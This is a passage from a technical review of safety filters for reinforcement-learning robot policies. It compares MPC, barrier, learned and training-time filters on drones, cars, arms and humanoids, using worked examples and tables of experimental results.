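Testing a plan takes much less computation than searching for one, so a robot can keep the planning horizon and avoid most of the computation. Without the test, the learned policies broke a limit in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes. With it, they broke none under nominal conditions. At first the filter applied only 4.4 per cent of the arm policy's proposals, because it also required each one to lower the cost function. Loosening that requirement raised the share to 97.1 per cent.

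*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* keeps the quadratic program of an MPC filter but learns its constraints by trial and error. The learned program has four variables, and about ten solver iterations are enough. On a cart-pole, it needs about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the MPC filter.

One-step filters can also be slow. *FAITH* compared its filter network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions that used the same critic. The search was 18 times slower. It was also less safe in one of two tests, where 96.9 per cent of its runs were free of violations, compared with 100 per cent for the network.

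A slow filter doesn't have to slow down the robot's basic control. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a sampling-based predictive filter for a four-legged robot that needs more computation per cycle than a barrier or reachability filter. The filter plans in parallel with the walking policy, which continues to run 50 times a second, so a delay makes the plan out of date but doesn't make the robot fall over. An outdated plan can still lead to a collision, because at 2 metres per second, a plan that arrives a tenth of a second late starts from a position 20 centimetres behind the robot.

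In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned planner with a predictive filter for a drifting car was 3.6 times faster on average than an MPC planner, but it needed more than 19 hours of training, while the MPC planner needed none.

### One Newton step on a whole trajectory

Ghezzi, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Then Optimize*, look for a middle way between a learned policy and full MPC. At each control step, their method does the following:

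1. Simulate the policy over the horizon with the dynamics model. This gives a trajectory of states and actions.
2. Linearise the dynamics and limits along this trajectory, and approximate the MPC cost by a quadratic function. The result is a quadratic program.
3. Take a single Newton step towards its solution. A backward pass through the trajectory, called a Riccati recursion, works out how a change at each moment affects the cost of everything after it. A forward pass then updates the actions.
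4. Shorten the step if it would violate the sign conditions on the solver's internal variables, and execute the first action.

Their theorem concerns the cost of the refined trajectory. Suppose the policy's action is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the MPC action. Small differences accumulate along the trajectory, so after $N$ steps the two trajectories differ by an amount proportional to

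$$G_N\,\varepsilon,\qquad G_N=\frac{L^N-1}{L-1}$$

where $L$ bounds how much the dynamics amplify a difference in one step. Near a solution, a Newton step squares the remaining error, apart from a constant factor. The refined cost $V_1$ therefore satisfies

$$|V_1-V^*|\ \le\ C\,G_N^2\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal cost and $C$ depends only on the problem. The cost error falls from order $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon^2$, so a policy that is twice as accurate leaves a quarter of the error after refinement.

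The constant can be large. With $L=1.05$ and a horizon of 40 steps, $G_N$ is about 121 and $G_N^2$ is about 14,600. In that case, the refinement is guaranteed to help only if the policy is already very close to MPC.

The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and costs, an MPC controller that stabilises the robot despite small disturbances, and a solution regular enough for Newton's method to converge. It also assumes that the policy stays within the limits and that its trajectory starts within the region where Newton's method converges. These are strong conditions for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

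An exact Newton step requires the second derivatives of the dynamics and constraints, weighted by Lagrange multipliers that the policy doesn't supply. Most MPC software uses the Gauss–Newton approximation instead, which leaves these terms out. Ghezzi and colleagues point out that the error then shrinks at best by a constant factor per step, rather than quadratically.

The method was tested on a simulated nano-quadcopter that had to follow a figure of eight, with a horizon of 40 steps (0.8 seconds). The table gives averages over three flights. The full MPC controller in the first row solves one quadratic program to convergence at every step.

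| Controller | Tracking cost | Violation cost | Solver or network time (ms) | Policy simulation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MPC | 0.101 | 0 | 1.86 | none |
| One Newton step from the previous plan | 0.119 | 0.024 | 1.00 | none |
| One Newton step from the policy's trajectory | 0.122 | 0.020 | 1.11 | 11.56 |
| Policy alone | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.16 | none |

The Newton step removed more than three quarters of the policy's excess tracking cost and 87 per cent of its violations. The theorem doesn't explain this large practical gain, because the experiment used Gauss–Newton steps and a policy that broke the speed limit.

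Ghezzi and colleagues put the computing time at roughly half that of full MPC. That figure excludes the 11.56 milliseconds spent simulating the policy, which they attribute mainly to slow Python code. They expect compiled code to be at least ten times faster, but it would have to be about fifteen times faster for the total to match full MPC. However, the robot can simulate the policy before the next measurement arrives, which cuts the delay between measurement and action to 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 1.00 for full MPC.

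In the second row of the table, a Newton step that starts from the previous plan, with no learned policy, did about as well. The policy therefore added almost nothing in this test that ordinary MPC software didn't already have. A learned starting point might matter more after a sudden change, when the previous plan is useless, but these three flights don't test that.

Both methods make a single correction, but the Newton step adjusts the whole trajectory, while a gradient step on one action changes only that action. Suppose the delivery robot must slow by 0.5 metres per second within the next second, which is ten control steps. Changing only the present action would require a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, five times what the brakes can deliver, so in practice the filter would brake fully for five steps in a row. A correction of the whole trajectory can brake at half strength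 for all ten steps.

Curvature also sets the length of the Newton step, so the designer doesn't have to choose a step size. But the method needs a model with usable derivatives along the whole trajectory, and a cost function for the task. It also moves the policy's action towards the one MPC would take even when the policy's action is already safe, so it isn't a minimal correction.

### Chattering at the boundary

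MPC filters can also be jerky. The standard version plans many steps ahead to find a safe continuation, but it minimises only the change to the current action. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that because the filter does not account for later corrections, it lets the robot run up to the edge of the safe region and then brakes hard. This causes *chattering*, the jerking back and forth at the edge that also affects switching filters.

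In the earlier example, the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second, 0.6 metres from the line, and the standard filter makes it coast for one step and then brake at the full 1 metre per second squared. If the policy keeps proposing an acceleration of 0.5, the squared changes to its actions over ten steps add up to $0.5^2+9\times1.5^2=20.5$. Braking at a steady 0.83 from the start also stops the robot at the line, with a total of only 17.8. The standard filter makes the robot coast first because it minimises only the first change, which is 0.5 for coasting and 1.33 for braking at 0.83.

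Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues count the changes over $M$ steps instead:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\ \sum_{j=0}^{M-1}0.85^{\,j}\,\lVert a_j-\pi(\bar s_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar s_j$ are the states the model predicts if the policy acts without a filter. The weights shrink because these predictions become less reliable. The new objective doesn't change the constraints, so it preserves recursive feasibility.

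In a test of the filter, a palm-sized Crazyflie drone tried to swing 1.5 metres to either side but had to stay within 0.75 metres. The drone oscillated near the boundary by 16.3 centimetres on average with the standard filter and by 3.6 centimetres with $M=10$. With $M=10$, the largest single correction also fell by about a third, and the commands changed far less abruptly.

The ten-step filter was smoother, but it altered 194 of 497 actions, compared with 76 for the standard filter, because it starts correcting earlier. In simulation, solving the problem took about 60 per cent longer. The filter must also be able to query the policy at future states, so it cannot be used with a human operating a joystick.

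The drone used a classical linear controller, not a learned policy. In cart-pole simulations, the team also filtered two reinforcement-learning policies. Across all the controllers tested in those simulations, the longer objective reduced the rate of change of the commands by up to 73 per cent.

A simpler remedy is to penalise every change in the action, as Tearle and colleagues did for their racing car. On the Crazyflie, this altered 299 actions, and the commands were still more than twice as jerky as with the ten-step filter. In simulation, it also slowed a fast but safe movement.

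Chattering can be a safety problem too. Engineers usually measure a model's error during smooth motion, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that rapid switching may push the error beyond the bound that the safety proof depends on. A gradient filter that acts only above a risk threshold also considers only the present action, so it could plausibly chatter in the same way, but their experiments don't include such a filter.

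### From an MPC shield to a learned regulator

*Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Elnagdi, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bonn, starts with MPC filters and ends by replacing them with a network.

The first of these filters protects a team of wheeled robots that must move the centre of their formation to a target. Each robot runs its own MPC filter, which keeps the robot's action close to the policy's and penalises being near its two neighbours and the nearest obstacle. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated trials with obstacles, in per cent.

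| Controller | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elnagdi's policy with the MPC filter | 96.2 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Same policy, filter switched off afterwards | 96.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard multi-robot policy | 51.8 | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| Standard policy, retrained with the filter | 60.3 | 0 | 39.7 |
| MPC without a learned policy | 6.9 | 0 | 93.1 |

For the standard policy, the filter turned most collisions into delays and only some into successes. Crowding made this worse. In a separate test with eight robots instead of three, there were no collisions, but the team ran out of time in 30 per cent of trials. The absence of collisions is impressive, but it is only an experimental result. The usual MPC proof doesn't apply because the filter has no terminal set and penalises closeness to obstacles instead of enforcing a minimum distance.

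Elnagdi also tested this filter on three real TurtleBots. The robots completed ten runs from five starting formations, three runs along an S-shaped path and four runs around obstacles, all without a collision. With the standard policy and no filter, they collided in every obstacle test. The seventeen filtered runs are encouraging but not conclusive, because a controller with a 10% chance of colliding in each run would still complete seventeen without a collision about one time in six.

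The second method addresses shields that are too strict. A conventional MPC shield treats each nearby obstacle as a hard constraint. Elnagdi argues that with several obstacles the solver often finds no solution and the robot freezes, even where a path exists. The *adaptive shield* moves the obstacles into the cost function, and a second reinforcement-learning agent, the supervisor, adjusts their weights while the robot drives. The supervisor isn't given the goal. It learns to follow the task policy in open space and to favour avoidance near obstacles.

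In three simulated environments, the conventional shield prevented every collision but reached the fewest goals in the two harder ones. The adaptive shield had almost no collisions and reached many more goals there. Elnagdi doesn't count solver failures, so the claim that adaptation reduces them rests on the new formulation, which gives the solver fewer hard constraints. The main score, goals divided by collisions, also slightly favors the adaptive shield because zero collisions count as one, so preventing the last collision doesn't improve the score. The real-world test was a demonstration with one ROSbot among obstacles.

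The third method drops the solver. A network called the *action regulator* receives the state, the policy's action $a$ and a predicted cost from two safety critics, and outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each component of the action:

$$\tilde a=\rho\odot a$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication component by component. The regulator learns to minimise $\beta\,Q_c(s,\tilde a)-\lambda\log\rho$. The first term favours safer actions, and the second stops the network from shrinking everything to zero.

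On simulated walking and swimming robots with a speed limit, the regulator caused up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods. The 126-fold figure comes from a single comparison, on one robot, against PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty. On a four-legged robot, the same version of the regulator had 36 times fewer violations than the strongest competing method, but its return was 41 per cent lower. On a two-legged robot, the safety editor of Yu and colleagues had about half as many violations as another version of the regulator, but the regulator's return was almost three times as high.

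Speed limits suit this method because smaller actions usually mean slower movement, but avoiding collisions often requires a larger action or one in the opposite direction. If the delivery robot's policy proposes an acceleration of 0.5 towards a wall, the regulator can reduce it to zero but can't apply the brakes, as a gradient step can. Elnagdi acknowledges this limitation, giving the example of a drone that needs more thrust to stay in the air. The regulator also has to experience violations to learn from them, and Elnagdi tested it only in simulation.

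Computing time seems a weak reason to give up planning with MPC on slow wheeled robots. The thesis presents the regulator as a way to avoid MPC's computation, but the MPC filter for robot teams in the same thesis ran 20 times a second with what Elnagdi calls negligible latency. The case for the regulator is better for robots with many joints, or where nobody has a usable model.

### How fair the comparisons are

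Many published comparisons with MPC reflect the design of the baseline more than the merits of planning. For example, Elnagdi's MPC controller without a learned policy ran out of time in 93 per cent of trials. It gave every robot the same target, the intended centre of the formation, while requiring the robots to keep their distance from each other. A planner that first assigned each robot its own place would probably have done much better. The MPC baseline in the ConBaT study has a similar weakness, since a differently designed planner drove safely in the same building.

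The drifting-car study kept the MPC planner's horizon and weights fixed on new tracks and describes this as the fair choice. It is a fair test of how well two finished controllers transfer, but an engineer would normally retune the planner. *AC-SMPC* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tuning can matter. A network adjusted the objective of an MPC controller but left its collision constraints in place, and the average time to reach the goal fell from 12.28 seconds with a fixed objective to 9.44 seconds. The method assumes that the obstacles' motion over the horizon is known, and it allows small constraint violations when constraints conflict.

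In the cart-pole tests of the learned quadratic program, the conventional filter planned with linearised dynamics, while the learned filter had trained on the simulator, which used the full nonlinear equations. In one tracking task with a large bias in the proposed actions, the conventional filter broke the limits on 68 per cent of steps, compared with 23 per cent without any filter. The learned filter never broke them. This shows the harm a poor model can do, but the tests didn't include a conventional filter that planned with a good model.

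The same filter also failed on a linear system, where its model should have been accurate. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters* attributes this to the short horizon, which it says lets the system drift into states where a violation is unavoidable. With a valid terminal set, recursive feasibility should prevent this, however biased the proposed actions are. The failure therefore suggests a fault in the baseline's terminal set, starting states or solver settings.

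The learned filter's own certificate isn't free of a model either. It applies only to linear systems, and checking it requires the system's matrices.

Elnagdi's conventional shield reduces the laser scan to four points, the nearest in each quarter of the robot's surroundings. The adaptive shield plans with the same four points, but the supervisor that sets its weights receives a fuller scan. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra scan data rather than better control.

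The better-matched experiments compare MPC filters only with each other. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) runs its filters in the same scenarios with the same horizons of one or two seconds. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues keep the constraints the same and change only the objective, so the smoother flight clearly comes from the longer objective. The learned one-step filters lack a comparison of this quality. *FAITH* reports no MPC baseline, and Elnagdi never compares the regulator with either MPC shield in the same thesis.

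## Whether a filter is enough for a policy trained without it

How well a filter works also depends on the policy it corrects. Some roboticists want a filter they can add to any finished policy, because retraining is expensive and whoever deploys a robot may not have the policy's training data. Others hold that a policy must train with the filter running so that it learns to account for the corrections. Results so far partly support both sides. Chen and Nan's guardrail prevented every collision of a frozen policy for a Panda arm, but when Zhang and colleagues applied gradient steps to an unconstrained running policy, it still broke its speed limit on 39 per cent of steps.

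### A robot facing a wall

A filter can prevent every collision and still stop a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot that sets its own velocity is 1 metre from a long wall, and its goal is 2 metres behind the wall and half a metre to the right. The policy heads straight for the goal, proposing 3 metres per second towards the wall and 0.5 to the right. A barrier filter with $k=1$ per second cuts the speed towards the wall to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed alone. The distance to the wall and the sideways distance to the goal then shrink by the same proportion each second, and after three seconds the robot is 5 centimetres from the wall and almost exactly opposite the goal. Even if there is an open door a metre to its left, the robot stays there, because the policy keeps proposing to move into the wall and the filter keeps cancelling that motion.

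A round obstacle can trap a robot too. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* for controllers that combine a pull towards a goal with a barrier constraint. In their example, the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and is centred 3 units above the goal, and the pull towards the goal is six times as strong sideways as vertically. Many paths end at the top of the obstacle, including one that starts well away from it.

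The same thing happens with a simple filter that removes only the motion into the obstacle. Suppose the robot is at the top of the obstacle, 4.5 units above the goal, and moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the edge. The policy pulls it back sideways with strength $6\varepsilon$. Because the edge slopes slightly there, the downward pull of 4.5 makes the robot slide outwards with strength $4.5\,\varepsilon/1.5=3\varepsilon$. The pull back is stronger, so the robot returns to the top. If the policy headed straight for the goal, its sideways pull would be only $\varepsilon$, and the robot would slide around the obstacle.

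Training can remove such traps. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filtered controller gets stuck on a round obstacle from a region of starting points, but after training, every plotted path reaches the goal. The paper notes that a linear controller with a filter always has at least one stopping point on such an obstacle, but training can make that point unstable, so that a slight nudge frees the robot.

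A better filter can also help without any change to the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) tested three filters on a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it faster than the robot could move. With model predictive shielding or a barrier filter based on a backup policy, the robot retreated to the pocket at every pass and never reached the goal. The third filter, gatekeeper, also checks whether the robot could safely follow its normal policy for a while and switch to the backup later. With gatekeeper, the robot retreated once and then drove to the goal.

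### Keeping a frozen policy on familiar ground

Corrections can also take a robot into states absent from its policy's training, where the policy may act unpredictably. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this on a real arm that sorted red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones. A diffusion policy trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 77 per cent of runs but broke the rule on keeping clear of the person on 67 per cent of time steps. With a barrier filter, it succeeded in only 43 per cent of runs. Plots of the arm's path show that the filter pushed it away from the person and out of the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy often failed to recover.

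Their own filter, PACS, only slows the arm down along the path that the policy chose:

1. It turns the policy's next few actions into a continuous trajectory.
2. Up to a thousand times a second, it considers following the trajectory for one short step and then braking to a stop on the same path. It computes every place the arm could occupy during this motion and every place the person could reach in the meantime.
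3. If these regions don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last braking motion that passed the test.

With PACS, the arm succeeded in 80 per cent of the sorting runs and never broke the rule. In three simulated tasks with a moving object, the average success rate was 69 per cent with PACS, 70 per cent with the filter off and 4 per cent with the barrier filter. The safety proof assumes known limits on the person's speed and acceleration and on the measurement errors.

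These results are good evidence that the kind of correction matters for a frozen policy. But the approach depends on what the policy observes. Römer and colleagues gave their policy camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so slowing down doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs. They also designed PACS for moving obstacles. If something permanently blocked the path, the arm would brake and wait indefinitely, and they leave replanning to future work.

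### Filtering during training

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig compare three changes to ordinary reinforcement learning:

- The filter corrects every action during training.
- The reward includes a penalty of $\alpha\lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2$ for each correction.
- Training runs start only from states where the filter can find a safe plan.

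The experiment used an MPC filter and policies trained with PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone in a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits. The table compares policies trained with all three changes to policies trained without a filter. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit (%) | Time per training step (ms) |
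|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8 | 2.3 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 | 11.6 |
| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22 | 13.5 |

The clearest benefit of training with the filter is that it reduces safety violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the team had softened the filter's constraints. Filtered policies also learned from less experience. The fastest passed a return of 200 in a little over half as many steps as the fastest policy trained without a filter, although each step took several times as long to compute.

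The gain in final performance is much smaller. Adding a filter to the policy trained without a penalty reduced its return by about a tenth. A simple penalty for violations during training recovered nearly half of that loss, and the best policy trained with the filter had a return only 2 per cent higher, with a standard deviation of about 14 points in each result. On the real drone, the return was 316.1 for $\alpha=1$ and 311.7 for a policy trained with a violation penalty alone, which flew more smoothly. For this task, a policy that had learned to roughly respect the limits performed nearly as well with the filter as one trained with it.

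Training with a filter can also make the policy dependent on it. With $\alpha=1$, removing the filter reduced the return from 214.1 to 31.2. With a larger penalty on corrections, the return stayed high without the filter, but the drone still exceeded its limits.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain why penalising corrections helps in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose a filter allows the delivery robot an acceleration of at most zero. Whether the policy proposes 0.5 or 1, the robot coasts and earns the same reward, so the training data don't show that 0.5 is closer to being acceptable. They call this *action aliasing*. A penalty on the size of the correction supplies the missing information, because proposing 1 is penalised more than proposing 0.5.

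Aliasing causes more trouble if the training algorithm differentiates through the filter. For the projection in Dalal and colleagues' linear layer, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one is

$$I-\frac{gg^{\top}}{g^{\top}g}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This matrix turns any change along $g$ into zero, so the policy gets no gradient in exactly the direction that the filter is correcting. In four simulated tasks with a deterministic policy, some training runs of this kind failed to converge. It usually worked better to treat the filter as part of the environment and let the policy learn from the outcomes. With extra loss terms, differentiating through the filter did at least as well, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The anticipation loss in the quadruped study of Ju, Peters and Arenz is a related remedy.

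### The theorem on filtered training

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter doesn't have to limit what a policy can learn, contrary to what many researchers assume. Let $\Omega$ be the largest safe set and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the actions after which the robot is certain to remain in $\Omega$. A perfect filter $\phi$ passes these actions unchanged and replaces any other with one of them.

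The theorem also assumes that every run starts in $\Omega$, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter don't change over time. The robot then stays safe throughout training. Any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter, provided its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold. As long as the same filter stays in place, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

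The central step of the proof is short. For any estimate $V$ of future reward, let $W(s,b)$ be the reward for executing action $b$ in state $s$, plus $\gamma$ times the average of $V$ in the next state. Then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A}W\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{b\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}W(s,b)$$

The left side is the best choice for a policy that may propose any action but has its proposals filtered, and the right side is the best choice for a policy restricted to safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Repeatedly applying either side leads to a single solution, so the best achievable values are equal too.

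The proof holds even if the filter makes large corrections, such as braking hard, because the policy can learn to propose the best safe action itself. A policy trained without the filter has no chance to learn this, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The example of the robot at the wall shows how bad the result can be.

The filter must block unsafe actions without blocking safe ones, which is a demanding requirement. The safety claim fails if the filter lets an unsafe action through. A filter that blocks safe actions limits training to the best policy it permits. For example, a filter with a wide fixed margin around every wall keeps the delivery robot out of narrow aisles, however long the policy trains.

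Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a walled square. One filter checked a learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could come to a stop. Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC) or CPO. Returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, training with the simulating filter was faster and reached the highest return.

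The zero count doesn't include the filter's preparation. Its fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the two tasks. The simulating filter could also use the simulator itself to predict the car's motion, so the experiments don't test model mismatch. They also don't test a policy that trains without the filter and then runs with it, which is the comparison that would settle the disagreement most directly.

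### FAITH and a humanoid robot

*FAITH* (October 2026) provides that comparison, and extends filtered training to a humanoid with 29 joints. Its critic $Q_h(s,a)$ predicts the worst future *harm*, a number that is positive when the robot enters a forbidden region and grows with the depth of the intrusion. The filter network learns by minimising

$$\lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\big[\,Q_h(s,a)+\delta\,\big]^+$$

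where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If some action is safe, the loss favours the smallest sufficient correction. If none is, the second term dominates and the filter looks for the least harmful action. An exact minimiser would come within $D^2/\lambda$ of the lowest predicted harm, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed actions. The task policy trains with the filter in place, on the task reward alone.

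*FAITH* includes a lemma that applies Oh and colleagues' theorem to this arrangement. The paper adds that the learned filter only approximates the perfect one, so the lemma is not a guarantee for the controller that runs on the robot.

In a car-racing task from a standard benchmark, policies trained with the filter averaged a return of 19.20 without a violation. When the policy trained without experiencing the filter's effect, the return fell to 8.96, and 1.6 per cent of runs were unsafe. A new policy trained with a finished filter reached 18.46, again without a violation. So the policy needs to adapt to the filter, but the two don't have to learn together. These are averages over only three training runs, and the unadapted policy had a slightly different filter, because the filter learns from the policy's experience.

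The humanoid had to follow velocity commands without entering a region that represents a person's space. In a harder version, it was also pushed at the start. The barrier filters in the table correct only the velocity command of a frozen walking policy, using a simple model of a point that moves at the commanded velocity. Each number comes from 4,096 simulated runs.

| Filter | Walking: safe runs (%) | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs (%) | Pushed: return |
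|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37 | 2,428 | 21.53 | 123.2 |
| Barrier, $k=0$ | 99.95 | 2,094 | 84.52 | 115.5 |
| Barrier, $k=1$ | 99.71 | 2,362 | 78.56 | 117.1 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95 | 2,365 | 85.45 | 80.0 |

In ordinary walking, the frozen policy with a simple filter did almost as well as *FAITH*, with the same return and about twelve unsafe runs instead of two. After a push, *FAITH* had the highest share of safe runs, but its lead was less than one percentage point and could be chance. *FAITH*'s return was lower because the robot steers its fall away from the protected region when it can't stay upright, which counts as safe here. A real Unitree G1 humanoid did the same in demonstrations, but these did not measure failure rates.

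Training with the filter therefore mattered a lot for the car but little for the walking humanoid. This is probably because the car's task rewards speed close to its limits, so the filter has to act often, while the humanoid can follow most commands without correction.

### Training a policy towards its own corrected actions

A policy could also learn from the filter during training and then run without it. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), Cao and Borrelli do this for a policy that imitates an expert. Each round of training has two parts:

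1. Take one gradient step that brings the policy's actions closer to the expert's.
2. Take $K$ safety steps. For each one, compute the policy's present actions on a set of training states, let the filter correct them, and adjust the network's weights to bring its actions closer to the corrected ones.

The usual alternative is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss, which leaves a bias. Suppose the expert's action is 1 and the safety limit is 0.6. Minimising $\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a-0.6)^2$ gives

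$$a=\frac{1+0.6\,\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 0.80 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.64 for $\lambda=10$, and exceeds 0.6 for any finite $\lambda$. With interleaving, an imitation step might move the action from 0.60 to 0.64. If every safety step halves the excess, three of them bring it back to 0.605, and more steps bring it as close to the limit as desired.

Cao and Borrelli prove that the excess on the training states shrinks to zero if $K$ grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof requires each safety step to move the policy's actions mainly towards the safe set. It also requires the filter to recompute its corrections at every step, unless the network can reproduce the corrected actions exactly.

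In tests of the method on a simulated racing car, the expert left the track or turned too far sideways in 31 of 120 episodes. The imitating policies all ran without a filter.

| Policy | Episodes with a violation (%) | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 15.3 | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the expert's filtered actions | 6.7 | 5.189 |
| Imitation with the best penalty weight | 5.8 | 5.136 |
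| Interleaved training, $\lambda=10$ | 1.0 | 5.139 |

Training on safe examples alone doesn't produce a safe policy, because small imitation errors can still carry the car over the limit. Interleaved training came much closer to safety without slowing the car down.

The theorem doesn't explain this result. On the track, the filter corrected only about 7 per cent of the training states. Since all states share network weights, around nine tenths of the change from each safety step fell on states that needed no correction. Cao and Borrelli trace the improvement to the training data. The policy drives while it learns and the expert labels the states it visits, so a safer policy collects safer examples. An ordinary imitating policy trained from scratch had violations in 13 of 360 episodes when an interleaved policy had collected its data, and in 110 when the data came from ordinary imitation.

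A violation in one of every hundred episodes is still too many for most robots. The expert with a run-time filter had no violations, though the filter added about 0.05 seconds to each lap. Cao and Borrelli call a run-time filter a sensible fallback because their guarantees cover only the training states.

### Matching the approach to the robot

If a third party supplies a policy that nobody can retrain, the best candidates are filters that rarely need to act or that keep the robot in situations covered by the policy's training. Braking along the intended path is suitable when the obstacles are people or vehicles that will move out of the way, but a permanent obstacle requires a filter or planner that can find another route.

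A separate filter is also practical when one robot has several controllers. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that uses either a conventional planner or a learned policy and applies the same filter to both. The filter slows the robot near obstacles and stops it at a critical distance. The planner's map misses obstacles in the cameras' blind spots, and the learned policy may steer the robot close to an obstacle to leave more room for the person it is guiding. The filter could then slow or stop the robot during a manoeuvre meant to keep that person safe.

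Training with the filter makes more sense when the task keeps the robot near its limits and the rules will stay the same. One filter can serve any number of task policies as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay fixed (Oh et al.). The same filter can handle moving obstacles if their positions are part of the state, but a new kind of failure requires a new filter, and a policy that learned to rely on the old one may then perform badly.

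Collisions in simulation do no damage, so the main reason to train with the filter there is to let the policy adapt to it. The extra computing time depends on the simulator. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training steps with the filter took about five times as long in a fast drone simulator, but only about 14 per cent longer in a slower one that also ran the drone's onboard software. If the policy has to learn on a real robot, the filter must run from the start and work before the policy has learned anything.
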